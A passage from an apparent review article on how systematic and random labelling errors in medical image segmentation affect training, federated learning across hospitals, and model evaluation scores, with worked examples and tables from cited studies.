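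The researchers then trained one network on the 62 smoothest outlines and another on the 62 roughest, regardless of who had drawn them. On the same 270 patients, the first scored 0.678 and the second 0.628. The smoothest outlines may also have come from patients who were easier to outline, so roughness may not explain the whole difference.

*Deep learning based automatic segmentation of organs-at-risk for 0.35 T MRgRT*, a study of lung radiotherapy, describes a similar split. Most deviations in the doctors' outlines appeared to even out with enough training data, but differences in how much of the oesophagus, spinal canal and aorta the doctors outlined remained a problem.

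Pathologists also have consistent habits. *Probabilistic Modeling of Inter- and Intra-observer Variability in Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) describes six who labelled the same tissue images. One often left tissue unmarked, and another assigned Gleason pattern 5 too readily. A model that learned to imitate each pathologist had an intersection over union of 0.51 to 0.69 with that pathologist's labels, while the pathologists averaged only 0.36 with each other. A model can only learn to imitate consistent behaviour, so habits probably explain some of the gap. The rest may arise because the model doesn't add random errors of its own.

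For the glioblastoma scans taken soon after surgery, a neurosurgeon graded the outlines on a scale from "very undersegmented" to "very oversegmented". Few outlines fell into the extreme categories, so Helland and colleagues combined all the imperfect ones into a single low-quality group. They found that these outlines did little harm, possibly because the errors were small, or because the group mixed outlines that were too large with ones that were too small and their effects cancelled out. Training separate networks on the two kinds of outline would help to show which explanation is right.

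In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues trained a separate model on each doctor's labels, using bedside data instead of images. Eleven intensive care consultants in Glasgow rated the same 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), using six measurements such as heart rate and drug doses. The 11 models then rated 2,600 records from another database. The models' average pairwise kappa was 0.255, and they agreed less about patients about to leave intensive care alive than about those about to die. With 60 records per model, some of this disagreement would probably have appeared even if one consultant had rated the records 11 times.

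### Errors concentrated in one group of patients

Errors can be systematic for some patients and not for others. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) compared outlines drafted by software with the corrected versions in the MAMA-MIA breast cancer scans, and found that the drafts were less accurate for younger women. Drafts reached a Dice score of 0.8 about 70% as often in patients aged 40 or under as in those aged 55 or over. Age explained only about 1% of the variation in draft quality, so many young patients had good drafts.

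The researchers trained one network on corrected outlines and another on drafts, with 349 patients from each age group. They scored both against the corrected outlines.

| Patients | Trained on corrected outlines | Trained on drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest group | 0.730 | 0.680 |
| Middle group | 0.733 | 0.713 |
| Oldest group | 0.770 | 0.746 |
| Gap between best and worst group | 0.040 | 0.066 |

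Training on drafts lowered scores by about 0.05 for the youngest group and 0.02 for the other two, so the gap widened by 66%.

Another experiment was a weak test of whether label quality matters. The researchers replaced some of the youngest group's corrected outlines with drafts, and the gap barely changed. But they used only drafts that two experts had rated "good" and that had a Dice score of at least 0.8, so the swap introduced only small errors.

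Label errors don't explain the whole gap, which was still 0.040 with corrected outlines. Giving each age group the same mix of easy and hard cases reduced the gap only to 0.036. Young women's tumours were on average 66% larger, and more varied in size, so they may be harder to outline. The corrected outlines may also be less accurate for young women, because the clinicians started from the drafts.

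A network can only confine an error to one group if it can recognise that group from the image. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, showed this with photographs of faces, where they could control the errors by narrowing the outlines of women's faces and leaving men's alone. As the share of women's outlines that were narrowed rose from none to all, the distance between the centres of the two groups in the network's internal features grew from 7.5 to 19.0. The network had learned to tell the groups apart more sharply and to draw women's faces smaller.

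If a network can't distinguish between patient groups, it spreads a labelling error in one group over everyone. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of breast density on mammograms, found that a group's size and how easily the network can recognise it have separate effects on who is harmed. Both vary in practice. For example, networks can identify self-reported race almost perfectly from chest X-rays, but may be much worse at identifying sex from retinal photographs.

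### Measuring the direction of an error

Dice can't distinguish random from systematic errors because it has no sign. The simplest signed measure is the volume difference:

signed difference = (labelled volume − reference volume) / reference volume

Suppose one hospital's outlines of four tumours differ in size from the reference outlines by +15%, −15%, +15% and −15%, while another hospital's are all 15% too large. The average size of the error is 15% at both hospitals, but the signed average is 0% at the first and +15% at the second. A project with a shared set of test scans can calculate both averages for each site.

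Comparing volumes alone does not reveal every systematic error. Outlines that are correct except for being 5 pixels too far left still have the right volume. Researchers therefore also need to measure displacement separately in each direction, and to report the volume wrongly included separately from the volume wrongly left out. All these measures depend on the reference, so if the reference is biased, as the experts' larger outlines in the PRO-GLIO trial may have been, a hospital whose outlines are correct will appear to have a systematic error.

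If the direction of a systematic labelling error is known, training can partly correct for it. Marcinkiewicz and Mrukwa changed the training loss to penalise marking healthy tissue as tumour more heavily than missing tumour. When the training outlines were much too wide, this raised Dice by about 0.015. The right amount of correction depended on how wide the outlines were.

### Confident learning

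Confident learning flags labels that conflict with a network's confident predictions. It needs only one label per image and no trusted reference. Parikh, Frank and colleagues adapted it to segmentation.

1. They split the images into five groups, trained a network on four and used it to predict the fifth, repeating this until every image had a prediction from a network that had never seen its label.
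2. For each class, they averaged the predicted probability of that class over all the pixels that carried its label. This average became the threshold for a confident prediction.
3. They flagged a pixel if the network predicted the opposite class with a probability above that class's threshold.
4. They counted flagged pixels separately by direction.

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0.80 for tumour and 0.95 for background. A pixel labelled background but with a predicted tumour probability of 0.85 counts as missing tumour. A pixel labelled tumour but with a predicted background probability of 0.97 counts as excess tumour. A pixel labelled background with a predicted tumour probability of 0.6 isn't flagged.

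For each image, the label error rate is the number of flagged pixels (excess plus missing) divided by the area covered by the label, the network's outline or both. The directional rate is excess pixels minus missing pixels, divided by the same area. With 30 excess and 90 missing pixels in an area of 1,000, the error rate is 0.12 and the directional rate is −0.06, which suggests that the label is too small.

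The method worked on the face photographs when some of the labels were correct. When half of the women's outlines were narrowed, the error rate was 15.0% for women and about 3% for men, and the directional rate was −6.1%. When all the women's outlines were narrow, the directional rate weakened to −2.9%, because the network had learned to draw them that way. The method also missed a small consistent difference in microscope images of cells, where the error rate barely changed after the researchers gave one group outlines about 4% larger.

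On real skin lesion images, before the researchers altered anything, the error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin, and the labels for darker skin seemed too small. Those labels may be worse, but lesions on darker skin may also be harder for the network to outline. The outlined lesions on darker skin were also smaller, so the same error at the edge raises the error rate more. Parikh, Frank and colleagues therefore describe the method as an indicator of possible label errors that experts should then review.

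*Decoupled Single-Mask Annotation Noise Detection via Cross-Sectional Patch Self-Consistency* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) describes another way to check single labels, without using a network's predictions. The study used CT scans of the heart's arteries from 1,000 patients. Arteries look much the same in cross-section along their length and from one patient to another, so the researchers cut about 3 million small cross-sections and searched for near-identical pairs. They treated a label as suspect if it differed from the labels of most of that cross-section's lookalikes.

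Serious disagreement occurred in 0.44% of cross-sections where the artery ran parallel to one of the scan's axes and 2.24% where it ran most obliquely. Zhu and Xu attribute the difference to drawing the labels slice by slice, because an oblique artery appears in each slice as a stretched oval with a blurred edge. Very thin arteries also had more errors. The errors were therefore concentrated in predictable places, but this does not show whether the labels there were usually too wide or too narrow.

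Giving suspect labels less weight in training raised Dice only from 0.812 to 0.814 but improved the agreement measured across the artery from 0.801 to 0.815. Like confident learning, the method misses systematic errors. If readers draw every artery too wide, the labels on similar-looking examples all match, so the method detects no errors.

### The systematic share of real disagreement

Vorontsov and Kadoury left open how much of the disagreement between real readers is systematic. Signed differences give a way to estimate it, because the average squared difference equals the square of the average difference plus the variance:

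average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

If a hospital's volumes differ from the reference by +5%, +25%, +10% and +20%, the average difference is 15%. The mean squared error is 287.5, which is the square of that average (225) plus the variance (62.5), so 78% of the squared error is systematic. Real estimates need many more than four cases, because a few random errors rarely average exactly zero.

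The share of labelling error that is systematic probably depends on the task. When radiologists and radiation oncologists outlined recurrent rectal cancers, no reader consistently differed from the others. When four doctors outlined the region where prostate cancer might remain after surgery, a network could usually identify which of them had drawn an outline.

Properly measuring how much labelling error is systematic takes several readers at several hospitals, each outlining the same patients twice. *Determination of institute-specific CTV-to-PTV prostate margins* used a small version of this design, with two oncologists each outlining the prostate in 10 patients twice, several weeks apart. The study combined each patient's four outlines into one measure of spread, so it didn't separate the doctors' consistent habits from their random slips. It describes all of the error as systematic, but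 in radiotherapy that means the error recurs at every session of a patient's treatment, because the machine follows the same outline each time. The error may still vary in direction from patient to patient.

Repeated outlines would also reveal disagreements that readers repeat on the same patient but that follow no pattern across patients. One reader might include a faint shadow both times while another leaves it out both times, and their roles might reverse for the next patient. These differences would average out over many patients, so a network would treat them as random error. People who want to keep every reader's label have the most reason to keep these disagreements.

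## Whether training across hospitals cancels their labelling differences

When several hospitals train one model together, one hospital's habit of drawing tumours too wide might offset another's habit of drawing them too narrow. Privacy rules often stop hospitals from pooling their scans, so some use federated learning, in which each site keeps its images and labels and sends only a model to a central server. Training on more labels helps random errors average out, but whether the sites' habits also cancel depends on how the server combines their models.

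### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for data on mobile phones, but it works the same way for hospitals.

1. A central server sends the current model to the sites.
2. Each site trains the model on its own images and labels, often for one pass through the data.
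3. Each site sends its changed model back.
4. The server averages the models' weights, the numbers that determine what a network does, and starts the next round with the result.

The average counts each site by how much data it has:

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is the model from site k, nₖ is that site's number of images and n is the total.

Averaging the weights of two networks can produce a useless network if they started training from different random weights. McMahan and colleagues showed this with networks that read handwritten digits. When both networks started from the same weights, their average did better than either. Federated averaging therefore gives every site the same model at the start of each round.

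Federated averaging gives exactly the same result as pooling the data if each site takes a single training step on all its images before the models are averaged. Each site's model becomes w − ηgₖ, where w is the shared starting weights, η is the step size and gₖ is the site's gradient. The average, weighted by each site's share of the images (nₖ / n), is w − η Σₖ (nₖ / n) gₖ, which is the result of one step on all the images in one place. Conflicting labels therefore affect the federated model just as they would affect a model trained on pooled data. Sites usually take many steps between averages, so their models drift towards their own labels. Even so, *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists*, a review, reports that federated and centralised training can give comparable results under ideal conditions.

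So federated averaging has no special ability to cancel differences in how hospitals label images. As with the pooled multiple sclerosis trials, the shared model may do worse at a hospital than a model trained only on that hospital's data.

### The influence of a large site

The MAMA-MIA breast MRI collection shows how unequal the weights can be. *Federated nnU-Net for privacy-preserving medical image segmentation* lists the collection's four patient cohorts, which researchers treat as four sites.

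| Cohort | Patients | Weight by size | Weight if all sites count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SPY 2 | 980 | 65% | 25% |
| Duke | 291 | 19% | 25% |
| I-SPY 1 | 171 | 11% | 25% |
| NACT | 64 | 4% | 25% |

The weights given to each cohort in training could decide which labelling convention a network follows, whether or not that convention is right. Suppose the I-SPY 2 labels left out the faint rim around each tumour and the other three cohorts' labels included it. If cohorts were weighted by size, a network trained with cross-entropy would give the rim a tumour probability of about 0.35 and leave it out for patients from all four cohorts. If they were weighted equally, the probability would be about 0.75 and the network would include the rim.

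This example assumes that the network can't tell the cohorts apart, but their scans differ. The NACT scans mostly have slices 2 mm thick, with about 60 slices per patient, while Duke's are mostly 1 mm thick, with about 169. A network could learn to associate such differences with each cohort's labels and reproduce a separate labelling style for each, much like a network conditioned on the site. The labelling habits would then neither cancel nor blend.

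### Labels that nobody can compare

With pooled data, a researcher can open two hospitals' outlines side by side and see that one includes the swelling around a tumour, but in a federation the server receives only model weights. Bujotzek and colleagues note that researchers may discover a site's poor labels only when the model's performance drops.

The cause of a low score isn't clear from the score, either. Each site usually tests the shared model against its own labels, so a low score could come from wrong labels, difficult scans or a different but reasonable labelling convention. Privacy measures may make checking harder still. Some projects combine the models inside secure hardware that keeps each site's contribution confidential, which limits what the organisers can learn from any one site's model.

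### Real disagreement in a simulated federation

Bujotzek and colleagues used six datasets to measure how label errors affect federated training. In five of them, the noisy labels came from randomly picked readers and the clean ones from a consensus. In the sixth, a set of breast MRI scans, software made the noisy labels and experts made the clean ones.

They divided each dataset into three to five sites. The lung scans went to sites by scanner manufacturer, the retinal photographs by source collection, the breast scans by cohort and one set of MRI scans by reader. The split was random for the prostate slides and by animal for the mouse scans. They then trained an nnU-Net under four scenarios:

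- all labels clean
- half of the labels noisy at every site
- all labels noisy at some sites and clean at the others
- all labels noisy

The table gives FedAvg's Dice scores, measured against clean labels. Where only some sites had noisy labels, the percentage is the noisy share of all training labels.

| Dataset | Images | All clean | Half noisy at every site | Only some sites noisy | All noisy |
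|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules, CT | 2,121 | 0.564 | 0.567 | 0.526 (29%) | 0.495 |
| Retinal photographs | 749 | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.890 (74%) | 0.861 |
| Prostate tissue slides | 476 | 0.321 | 0.335 | 0.324 (67%) | 0.306 |
| Mouse tumours, CT | 452 | 0.925 | 0.927 | 0.910 (33%) | 0.905 |
| MRI with four readers | 120 | 0.812 | 0.805 | 0.774 (48%) | 0.748 |
| Breast tumours, MRI | 1,506 | 0.683 | 0.615 | 0.633 (69%) | 0.631 |

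Replacing all the clean labels with noisy ones lowered Dice by 0.064 to 0.071 on the lung, retinal and four-reader MRI sets, so joint training clearly did not cancel the disagreement there. Dice fell less on the mouse and prostate sets, but the prostate scores are barely informative because the consensus is so unreliable.

Noisy labels spread evenly over the sites did almost no harm in five of the six datasets. One reason is that a random reader usually agrees with the consensus. If three of four readers mark a pixel as tumour, the majority label is tumour, and a randomly picked reader marks it as tumour 75% of the time. An equal mix of majority labels and labels from randomly picked readers then gives a tumour probability of 0.875, above the usual cut-off of 0.5.

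Noise confined to some sites did more harm on average than noise spread across sites, but the comparison is inexact because the share of noisy labels differed (74% instead of 50% on the retinal photographs, for example). The four-reader MRI set gives the fairest comparison because about half the labels were noisy either way. Dice fell by 0.007 when the noise was spread out and by 0.038 when two of the four sites had all of it. On the lung scans, noise at two sites lowered Dice by 0.038 although it affected only 29% of the labels. Those two sites may have counted for more in the test than in training, because the researchers averaged the scores over sites.

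The breast scans were the exception. Spreading the noisy labels over every site lowered Dice by 0.068, the largest drop for that dataset. Unlike a reader who errs at random, software may repeat the same mistake on similar tumours. If the drafts always missed a certain kind of tissue, training on half drafts and half expert labels would put the network's probability for that tissue near 0.5, so it might or might not mark it as tumour. That wouldn't explain why drafts alone did no worse than the mixture, but the confidence intervals for the three noisy scenarios overlap, so their order may be due to chance.

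The benchmark is weaker evidence about hospitals' labelling habits than its design suggests. Only the four-reader MRI dataset was divided by reader. In most of the other datasets, a noisy site received outlines from a mix of readers, so its errors were closer to random than those of a hospital that always draws its outlines too wide.

### Four alternatives to plain averaging

Bujotzek and colleagues compared FedAvg with four methods that aim to cope with differences between sites or with unreliable labels.

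**FedA3I** (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives more influence to sites with better labels. It starts with some rounds of ordinary averaging, which should produce a model somewhere between the sites' labelling styles. Each site then measures how much this model disagrees with its labels just inside and just outside its outlines. A large disagreement inside suggests that the outlines are too wide, and a large one outside suggests that they are too narrow. The site sends only these two numbers to the server, which sorts the sites into two groups and calculates a quality weight for each. When the server averages the network, a site's influence depends mainly on its size in the early layers and mainly on its label quality in the deep layers, where label errors do more damage.

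Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated errors, moving each site's outlines in or out by a typical distance with some random variation. Sorting sites this way relies on some drawing too wide and others too narrow, so it can't detect an error that every site shares. The server would also have very little information to sort by in a small federation of three to five sites.

**IOP-FL** (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives each site its own model, which it updates with a mixture of the changes learned from all sites and those learned from local data. It also keeps a memory of earlier rounds, which steadies training. The method is designed mainly for differences in scanners and patients, but a site's own model will also learn local labelling habits. For hospitals outside the federation, IOP-FL combines the sites' models layer by layer, using the new hospital's unlabelled scans to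 choose the mixture. Without labels, the method can't learn how the new hospital draws its outlines. The benchmark tested only the version for participating sites.

*FedCorr* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tries to repair wrong labels. Each site sends the server one number that describes how scattered its model's predictions are. Wrong labels tend to scatter predictions, so the server uses this number to separate clean sites from noisy ones. At the noisy sites, the method picks out images whose labels the model fits badly and replaces those labels with the shared model's predictions. It then trains on the clean sites only, relabels more images at the noisy sites, and finishes with ordinary model averaging over all sites.

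Xu and colleagues built FedCorr to classify everyday photographs, and the labelling errors they simulated were random. If a hospital always left out the rim of a tumour, its predictions would probably be consistent, and FedCorr would probably treat its labels as clean.

**FedSelect**, introduced in *Proxy-Validated Importance-Aware Federated Sample Selection with Meta Learning* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2025), leaves out some of the training images. It estimates how useful each image is from how training on it progresses, and checks the estimates on a small part of each site's data. The estimates determine which images the site trains on and how much weight the site gets. In the benchmark, sites trained on 75% of their images and reserved 10% for the check. The reserved images may carry the same labelling habits as the rest, so the check can't detect an error that affects all of a site's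 labels.

### How the methods compared

Averaging the published Dice scores over the six datasets gives the following results.

| Method | All clean | Half noisy at every site | Only some sites noisy | All noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.706 | 0.696 | 0.676 | 0.658 |
| FedA3I | 0.670 | 0.665 | 0.647 | 0.636 |
| IOP-FL | 0.713 | 0.709 | 0.680 | 0.668 |
| FedCorr | 0.669 | 0.679 | 0.662 | 0.642 |
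| FedSelect | 0.721 | 0.707 | 0.686 | 0.671 |

FedSelect ranked first overall, followed by IOP-FL and then plain FedAvg. But FedSelect led FedAvg by 0.015 with clean labels and 0.013 with noisy ones, so most of its advantage probably has little to do with label errors. Clean labels helped much more than a better method, raising FedAvg's average by 0.048 over noisy ones. With noisy labels, FedSelect recovered only about a quarter of that.

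FedA3I and FedCorr often made results worse. On the retinal photographs with clean labels, FedAvg scored 0.932, FedA3I 0.847 and FedCorr 0.822. FedCorr may have replaced correct labels with the model's mistakes. It did best on the prostate slides, whose consensus labels are unreliable.

Few of the gains over FedAvg were statistically significant. Across roughly 13,000 paired comparisons, only IOP-FL had a significant gain in Dice, with a mean of 0.003. With so many pairs, even a tiny improvement can be significant if it is consistent. FedSelect was significantly better at finding the right lesions, but its mean Dice gain of 0.002 was not significant. It could still rank first because the ranking gave each dataset equal weight, so the 120 MRI scans counted as much as the 2,121 lung scans.

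The comparison also slightly favoured the four newer methods, because the researchers tuned those methods' settings on the benchmark's own validation data, while plain averaging had no such settings. A federation that doesn't know what errors its labels contain therefore has little reason to expect much from switching methods.

### Wrong labels in the glioblastoma federation

Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) showed how wrong labels from a real site affect federated training. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, they trained a model to outline glioblastomas with data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents, using federated averaging weighted by each site's amount of data.

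The organisers looked for faults by watching the shared model's scores during training, which revealed only those bad enough to lower the overall score. Sites could then correct them, but the interruptions took up training time. The labels at one hospital, Site 48, were also wrong, but the organisers found out only after training, when they compared the sites' scores and saw that the model had done unusually badly there. A small sample of scans that the site shared contained similar errors.

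Site 48 contributed 46 patients, about 0.7% of the total. Pati and colleagues think its labelling errors did little damage because the site was so small, but they don't know how much better the model would have been without those errors. At a site with I-SPY 2's share of the data, the same errors could have been the main influence on the model. Small sites with unusually good labels also have little influence on the model.

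To prevent such errors, the project had given every site a labelling protocol with example pictures and common mistakes, held interactive training sessions, and supplied software that drafted outlines for experts to correct. In a survey afterwards, 96% of the sites called the written guidance on preparing their data essential. But Site 48 shows that guidance doesn't guarantee correct labels. Pati and colleagues recommend automatically alerting a site when its scores are unusually low, so that its staff can look at the failed cases themselves.

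The federation still produced a much better model than the initial one, which was trained on public data from 231 patients. The initial model had a Dice score of 0.62 for the tumour core on the sites' validation scans, and the final model's was 33% higher. However, most of the improvement came early. A preliminary federation with 2,471 patients did about as well on unfamiliar sites as the final one, which had more than twice as many. Pati and colleagues point out that the preliminary model's errors were already within the range of disagreement between experts, which left little room for measurable improvement.

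### Two ways of labelling in a German network

In *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024) trained models at six of the 38 university hospitals in Germany's RACOON radiology network. The models outlined three kinds of abnormality on lung CT scans: consolidation, ground-glass opacity (a hazy area) and fluid around the lung. The hospitals in Munich, Essen and Frankfurt drew their labels by hand, while those in Berlin, Cologne and Kiel corrected drafts from an nnU-Net.

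The researchers measured this difference without moving any scans, by counting the separate pieces in each site's labels. Labels from sites that started from drafts had many more pieces than those from sites that drew by hand. The researchers blame the mixture of labelling methods on specifications that were not detailed enough.

The researchers trained one federation on the three hand-labelled sites, another on the three that corrected drafts, and a third on all six. They gave every site the same weight, unlike the glioblastoma project. In each case, the best approach was to average the shared model's predictions with those of the hospital's own model, which reintroduces local labelling habits.

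| Sites trained together | Dice | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Three with hand-drawn labels | 0.47 | 127.9 mm |
| Three with corrected drafts | 0.41 | 128.0 mm |
| All six | 0.44 | 136.5 mm |

Doubling the number of sites to six did not improve overlap, since the average Dice for all six was the midpoint of the two separate results. The Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two outlines are, got worse. The researchers conclude that adding sites can make a model worse when their data differ too much. The hospitals differed in their scanners as well as their labels. Federated training still outperformed each hospital's own model in every comparison.

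Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues advise future projects to agree on a detailed data specification and a glossary before labelling starts, run automatic checks on each site's files, and inspect the data by hand where a model does badly. The automatic checks could also count the pieces in each site's labels. A hospital can do this before training and needs to share only the resulting number.

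## What errors in the test labels do to a model's score

A test score measures how well a model's output agrees with the reference labels. Where those labels are wrong, a model loses points for correct answers and gains points for repeating the labellers' mistakes. Cabitza (2026) describes the assumption that correct, objective labels are available as perhaps the most fundamental flaw in medical machine learning.

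The effect is easiest to calculate for a yes-or-no question. Suppose a model is right on a share a of images, and a share e of the test labels are wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect model scores 0.90, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 0.86, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.82. These models stay in the right order, although the gaps between them shrink. But a model that has learned all of the labellers' mistakes is also right 90% of the time, and it scores 1.00.

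When the same people label the training and test images, a model can easily learn their errors and be scored as correct for repeating them. *Precise prostate contours* (Song, Dornisch and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which radiation oncologists' outlines of the prostate on CT were on average 30% larger than the gland but covered only 84% of it. A model that reproduced such outlines exactly would have a Dice score of 1 against them, but about 2 × 0.84 / (1 + 1.30) = 0.73 against the real prostate.

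### Why agreement between readers is not a ceiling

Researchers often treat the agreement between two readers as the highest score a model could reach. Saluja, Kovanlikaya and colleagues (2025) call it an "upper bound" and a "practical ceiling" in *BPD-Neo*, a set of lung MRI scans from 40 newborns. The lung outlines drawn by two reviewers had a mean Dice score of 0.955 with each other on 11 scans, and a network scored 0.951 across the whole set. Saluja and colleagues conclude that the network is well optimised for the task.

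A model can agree with each of two readers better than they agree with each other, so the agreement between readers is not a ceiling on the model's score. For example, if two readers outline a round tumour as concentric spheres with radii of 9 mm and 11 mm, their Dice score is 2 × 9³ / (9³ + 11³), or 0.71. A model that draws a radius of 10 mm scores 0.84 against the smaller outline and 0.86 against the larger one.

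The difference between two readers' measurements includes both readers' errors, while the difference between a perfect model and one reader includes only that reader's error. If each reader's error in the radius is independent with variance σ², the difference between two readers has variance 2σ², and the difference between a reader and a perfect model has variance σ². A model that only matches the agreement between readers may therefore make errors as large as a typical reader's, so the lung network may still have room to improve.

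Disagreement does impose some limit. In the sphere example, no single outline can score above 0.85 against both readers at once.

Some models have scored higher than the agreement between human experts, which is supposed to be the ceiling. For childhood brain tumours, Piffer and colleagues report a higher median Dice score for their network than for two radiologists compared with each other, in all five tumour groups. The gap was widest for low-grade gliomas, where the network scored 0.82 and the radiologists 0.72. But the network had easier cases, because the researchers kept poor-quality scans out of its test set, while the radiologists' 20 patients came from both the training and test sets.

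*Computer-aided segmentation on MRI for prostate radiotherapy, part II* (2022) had five readers outline the prostate on 50 scans and compared 114 networks with their consensus. On scans taken to plan treatment, one network scored 0.931 and the readers scored 0.903, where 1 is perfect agreement. The consensus came from the readers' own outlines, which should have raised their scores. The network's lead may be inflated if the researchers chose that network from the 114 by its test score.

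*Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026) tested a language model that converts written reports into fixed categorical items. The model's accuracy was no lower on the items where readers agreed least, but the main analysis covered only 17 items, too few to rule out a moderate effect of reader disagreement.

### Two sets of labels for the same prostate scans

Meglič, Sunoqrot and colleagues (2023), in *Label-set impact on deep learning-based prostate segmentation on MRI*, measured how much the choice of labels changes a model's score. They obtained two expert label sets for the same 198 scans from PROSTATEx, a public collection. For set A, two radiology residents drew the outlines and two expert radiologists reviewed them. For set B, imaging experts drew them and radiation oncologists in Miami reviewed them. The median Dice score between the two sets was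 0.891 for the whole prostate and 0.703 for the peripheral zone, the outer part of the gland. Whole-prostate outlines were typically about 9% larger in set A than in set B.

The researchers also had 233 scans from their own hospital in Trondheim, Norway, which a radiology resident had outlined. They trained one nnU-Net on set A and another on set B, and tested both on the Trondheim scans. They trained a third on the Trondheim scans, tested it on the PROSTATEx scans, and scored the same outputs against each label set. The table gives medians for the whole prostate.

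| Experiment | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on this set, tested in Trondheim: Dice | 0.933 | 0.916 |
| Same experiment: volume relative to the Trondheim labels | +6.7% | −3.7% |
| Trained in Trondheim, tested against this set: Dice | 0.922 | 0.908 |

Training on different labels for the same images changed the measured volume by about 10 percentage points. The Trondheim model's Dice score changed by 0.014 when only the test labels were different, even though the model drew the same outlines in both tests.

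For the last experiment, Meglič and colleagues report volume differences of +8.5% against set A and −3.2% against set B, and say the model's outlines were too large when judged by set A. That conflicts with their other results, in which set A has the larger outlines. The figures fit those results if they show how much larger or smaller the labels were than the model's outlines. The model's outlines would then be smaller than set A's and larger than set B's.

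In a further experiment, the researchers trained one network on each label set, using 148 of the scans, and tested both on the other 50. Each network scored higher against the label set it was trained on. But even against the other set, each network agreed with the labels better than the two groups of experts agreed with each other. The two networks' outlines also agreed with each other more closely than the experts' did.

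Meglič and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks learned the anatomy instead of mimicking the labels. The result may show only that each network averaged out its labellers' random errors and kept part of their style, which would explain why the volumes still differed. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same scans, may also share mistakes, so their greater consistency doesn't prove that they are accurate.

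In a later study, Song and colleagues tried to build a better reference. Two radiologists and two radiation oncologists met weekly for about four months and reviewed every slice of 68 scans at least twice, discussing any edge that one of them thought was off by more than 1 mm. Six AI tools had median Dice scores of 0.80 to 0.94 against the panel's outlines, and most underestimated the prostate's volume.

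Part of that underestimate may come from the panel's rules. The panel preferred an outline that was too large to one that was too small, so it included any tissue at the lower tip that might be prostate, and tissue that it couldn't clearly separate from the seminal vesicles. A tool that had learned a stricter rule would score lower for following it.

### Scoring against several readers

A project with several outlines of each test image has to decide how to combine them. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) lists studies that kept every pixel that any reader marked, only the pixels that all readers marked, or those that a majority marked. This choice can affect the score more than the choice of model does. With the 9 mm and 11 mm outlines, a model that draws 11 mm scores 1.00 against the pixels that either reader marked and 0.71 against those that both marked. Standard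 fusion methods also produce different references. Abhishek and colleagues found that majority voting and STAPLE did not agree very closely on skin lesions.

Averaging the model's scores over the readers avoids this choice but can favour a model that copies one reader. A copy of the 9 mm outline scores 1.00 against one reader and 0.71 against the other, for an average of 0.854, while the 10 mm outline averages 0.851. Reporting the lowest score as well shows the difference between them, with 0.71 for the copy and 0.84 for the 10 mm outline.

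For yes-or-no labels, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, propose scoring a model against the share of readers who said yes. They adapt the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. In their version, pᵢ is the share of readers who called image i positive:

soft area = Σ pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) / (n⁺ × n⁻)

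The sum runs over every pair in which the model ranks image j above image i. n⁺ is the sum of pᵢ over all images, and n⁻ is the sum of 1 − pᵢ over all images.

Suppose the shares for four images are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. One model ranks them in that order, and another swaps the first two. Both score a perfect 1 against majority labels, since each ranks the two positives above the two negatives. Their soft areas are 0.84 and 0.74. The highest soft area possible for these images is 0.84, so a soft area can't be compared with an ordinary one.

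Lionetti and colleagues compared four networks on photographs of skin lesions and on chest X-rays. Using soft scores changed the ranking of the networks on several tasks, sometimes including which came first. The rankings from soft scores were also more stable when the researchers resampled the readers' labels. These results don't show that the new top-ranked networks are better for patients, and Lionetti and colleagues say the clinical effect still needs study.

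### The model as one more reader

*MS-DKC* (2026), a framework for designing segmentation models, warns that treating one annotation as perfect truth can create "a false sense of certainty". It recommends judging a model against how much readers disagree with each other.

One way to do this is to treat the model as an extra reader. Researchers measure how well the readers agree with each other, then check whether the model agrees with them equally well. In the stroke study, *USE-Evaluator* did this with three experts and a model trained on only one expert's labels. The experts agreed with the model about as well as with each other.

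A model can match expert performance more easily when the experts disagree more. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when experts agree little on the reference answers, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. Matching expert performance on such a test may therefore be very weak evidence of a model's skill.

The result also depends on the readers' experience. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a study with 652 physicians in which an AI model did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than expert dermatologists.

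### Carrying doubt about the label into the score

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied models that use photographs to choose among 419 skin conditions. For each case, several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they thought possible.

The usual method of combining dermatologists' rankings gives a condition 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third, and treats the condition with the most points as the correct answer. In one case with six dermatologists, haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, gets 3.5 points and melanoma, a dangerous cancer, gets 3.33, if tied conditions each receive full points. One model's three suggestions included haemangioma but not melanoma. The usual method would mark the model correct, although five of the six dermatologists had listed melanoma.

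Stutz and colleagues replace the single answer with a range of possible answers:

1. They convert the points into shares that add up to 1.
2. They draw 1,000 slightly different versions of these shares at random. A reliability setting, which represents how far they trust the dermatologists, controls how much the versions vary.
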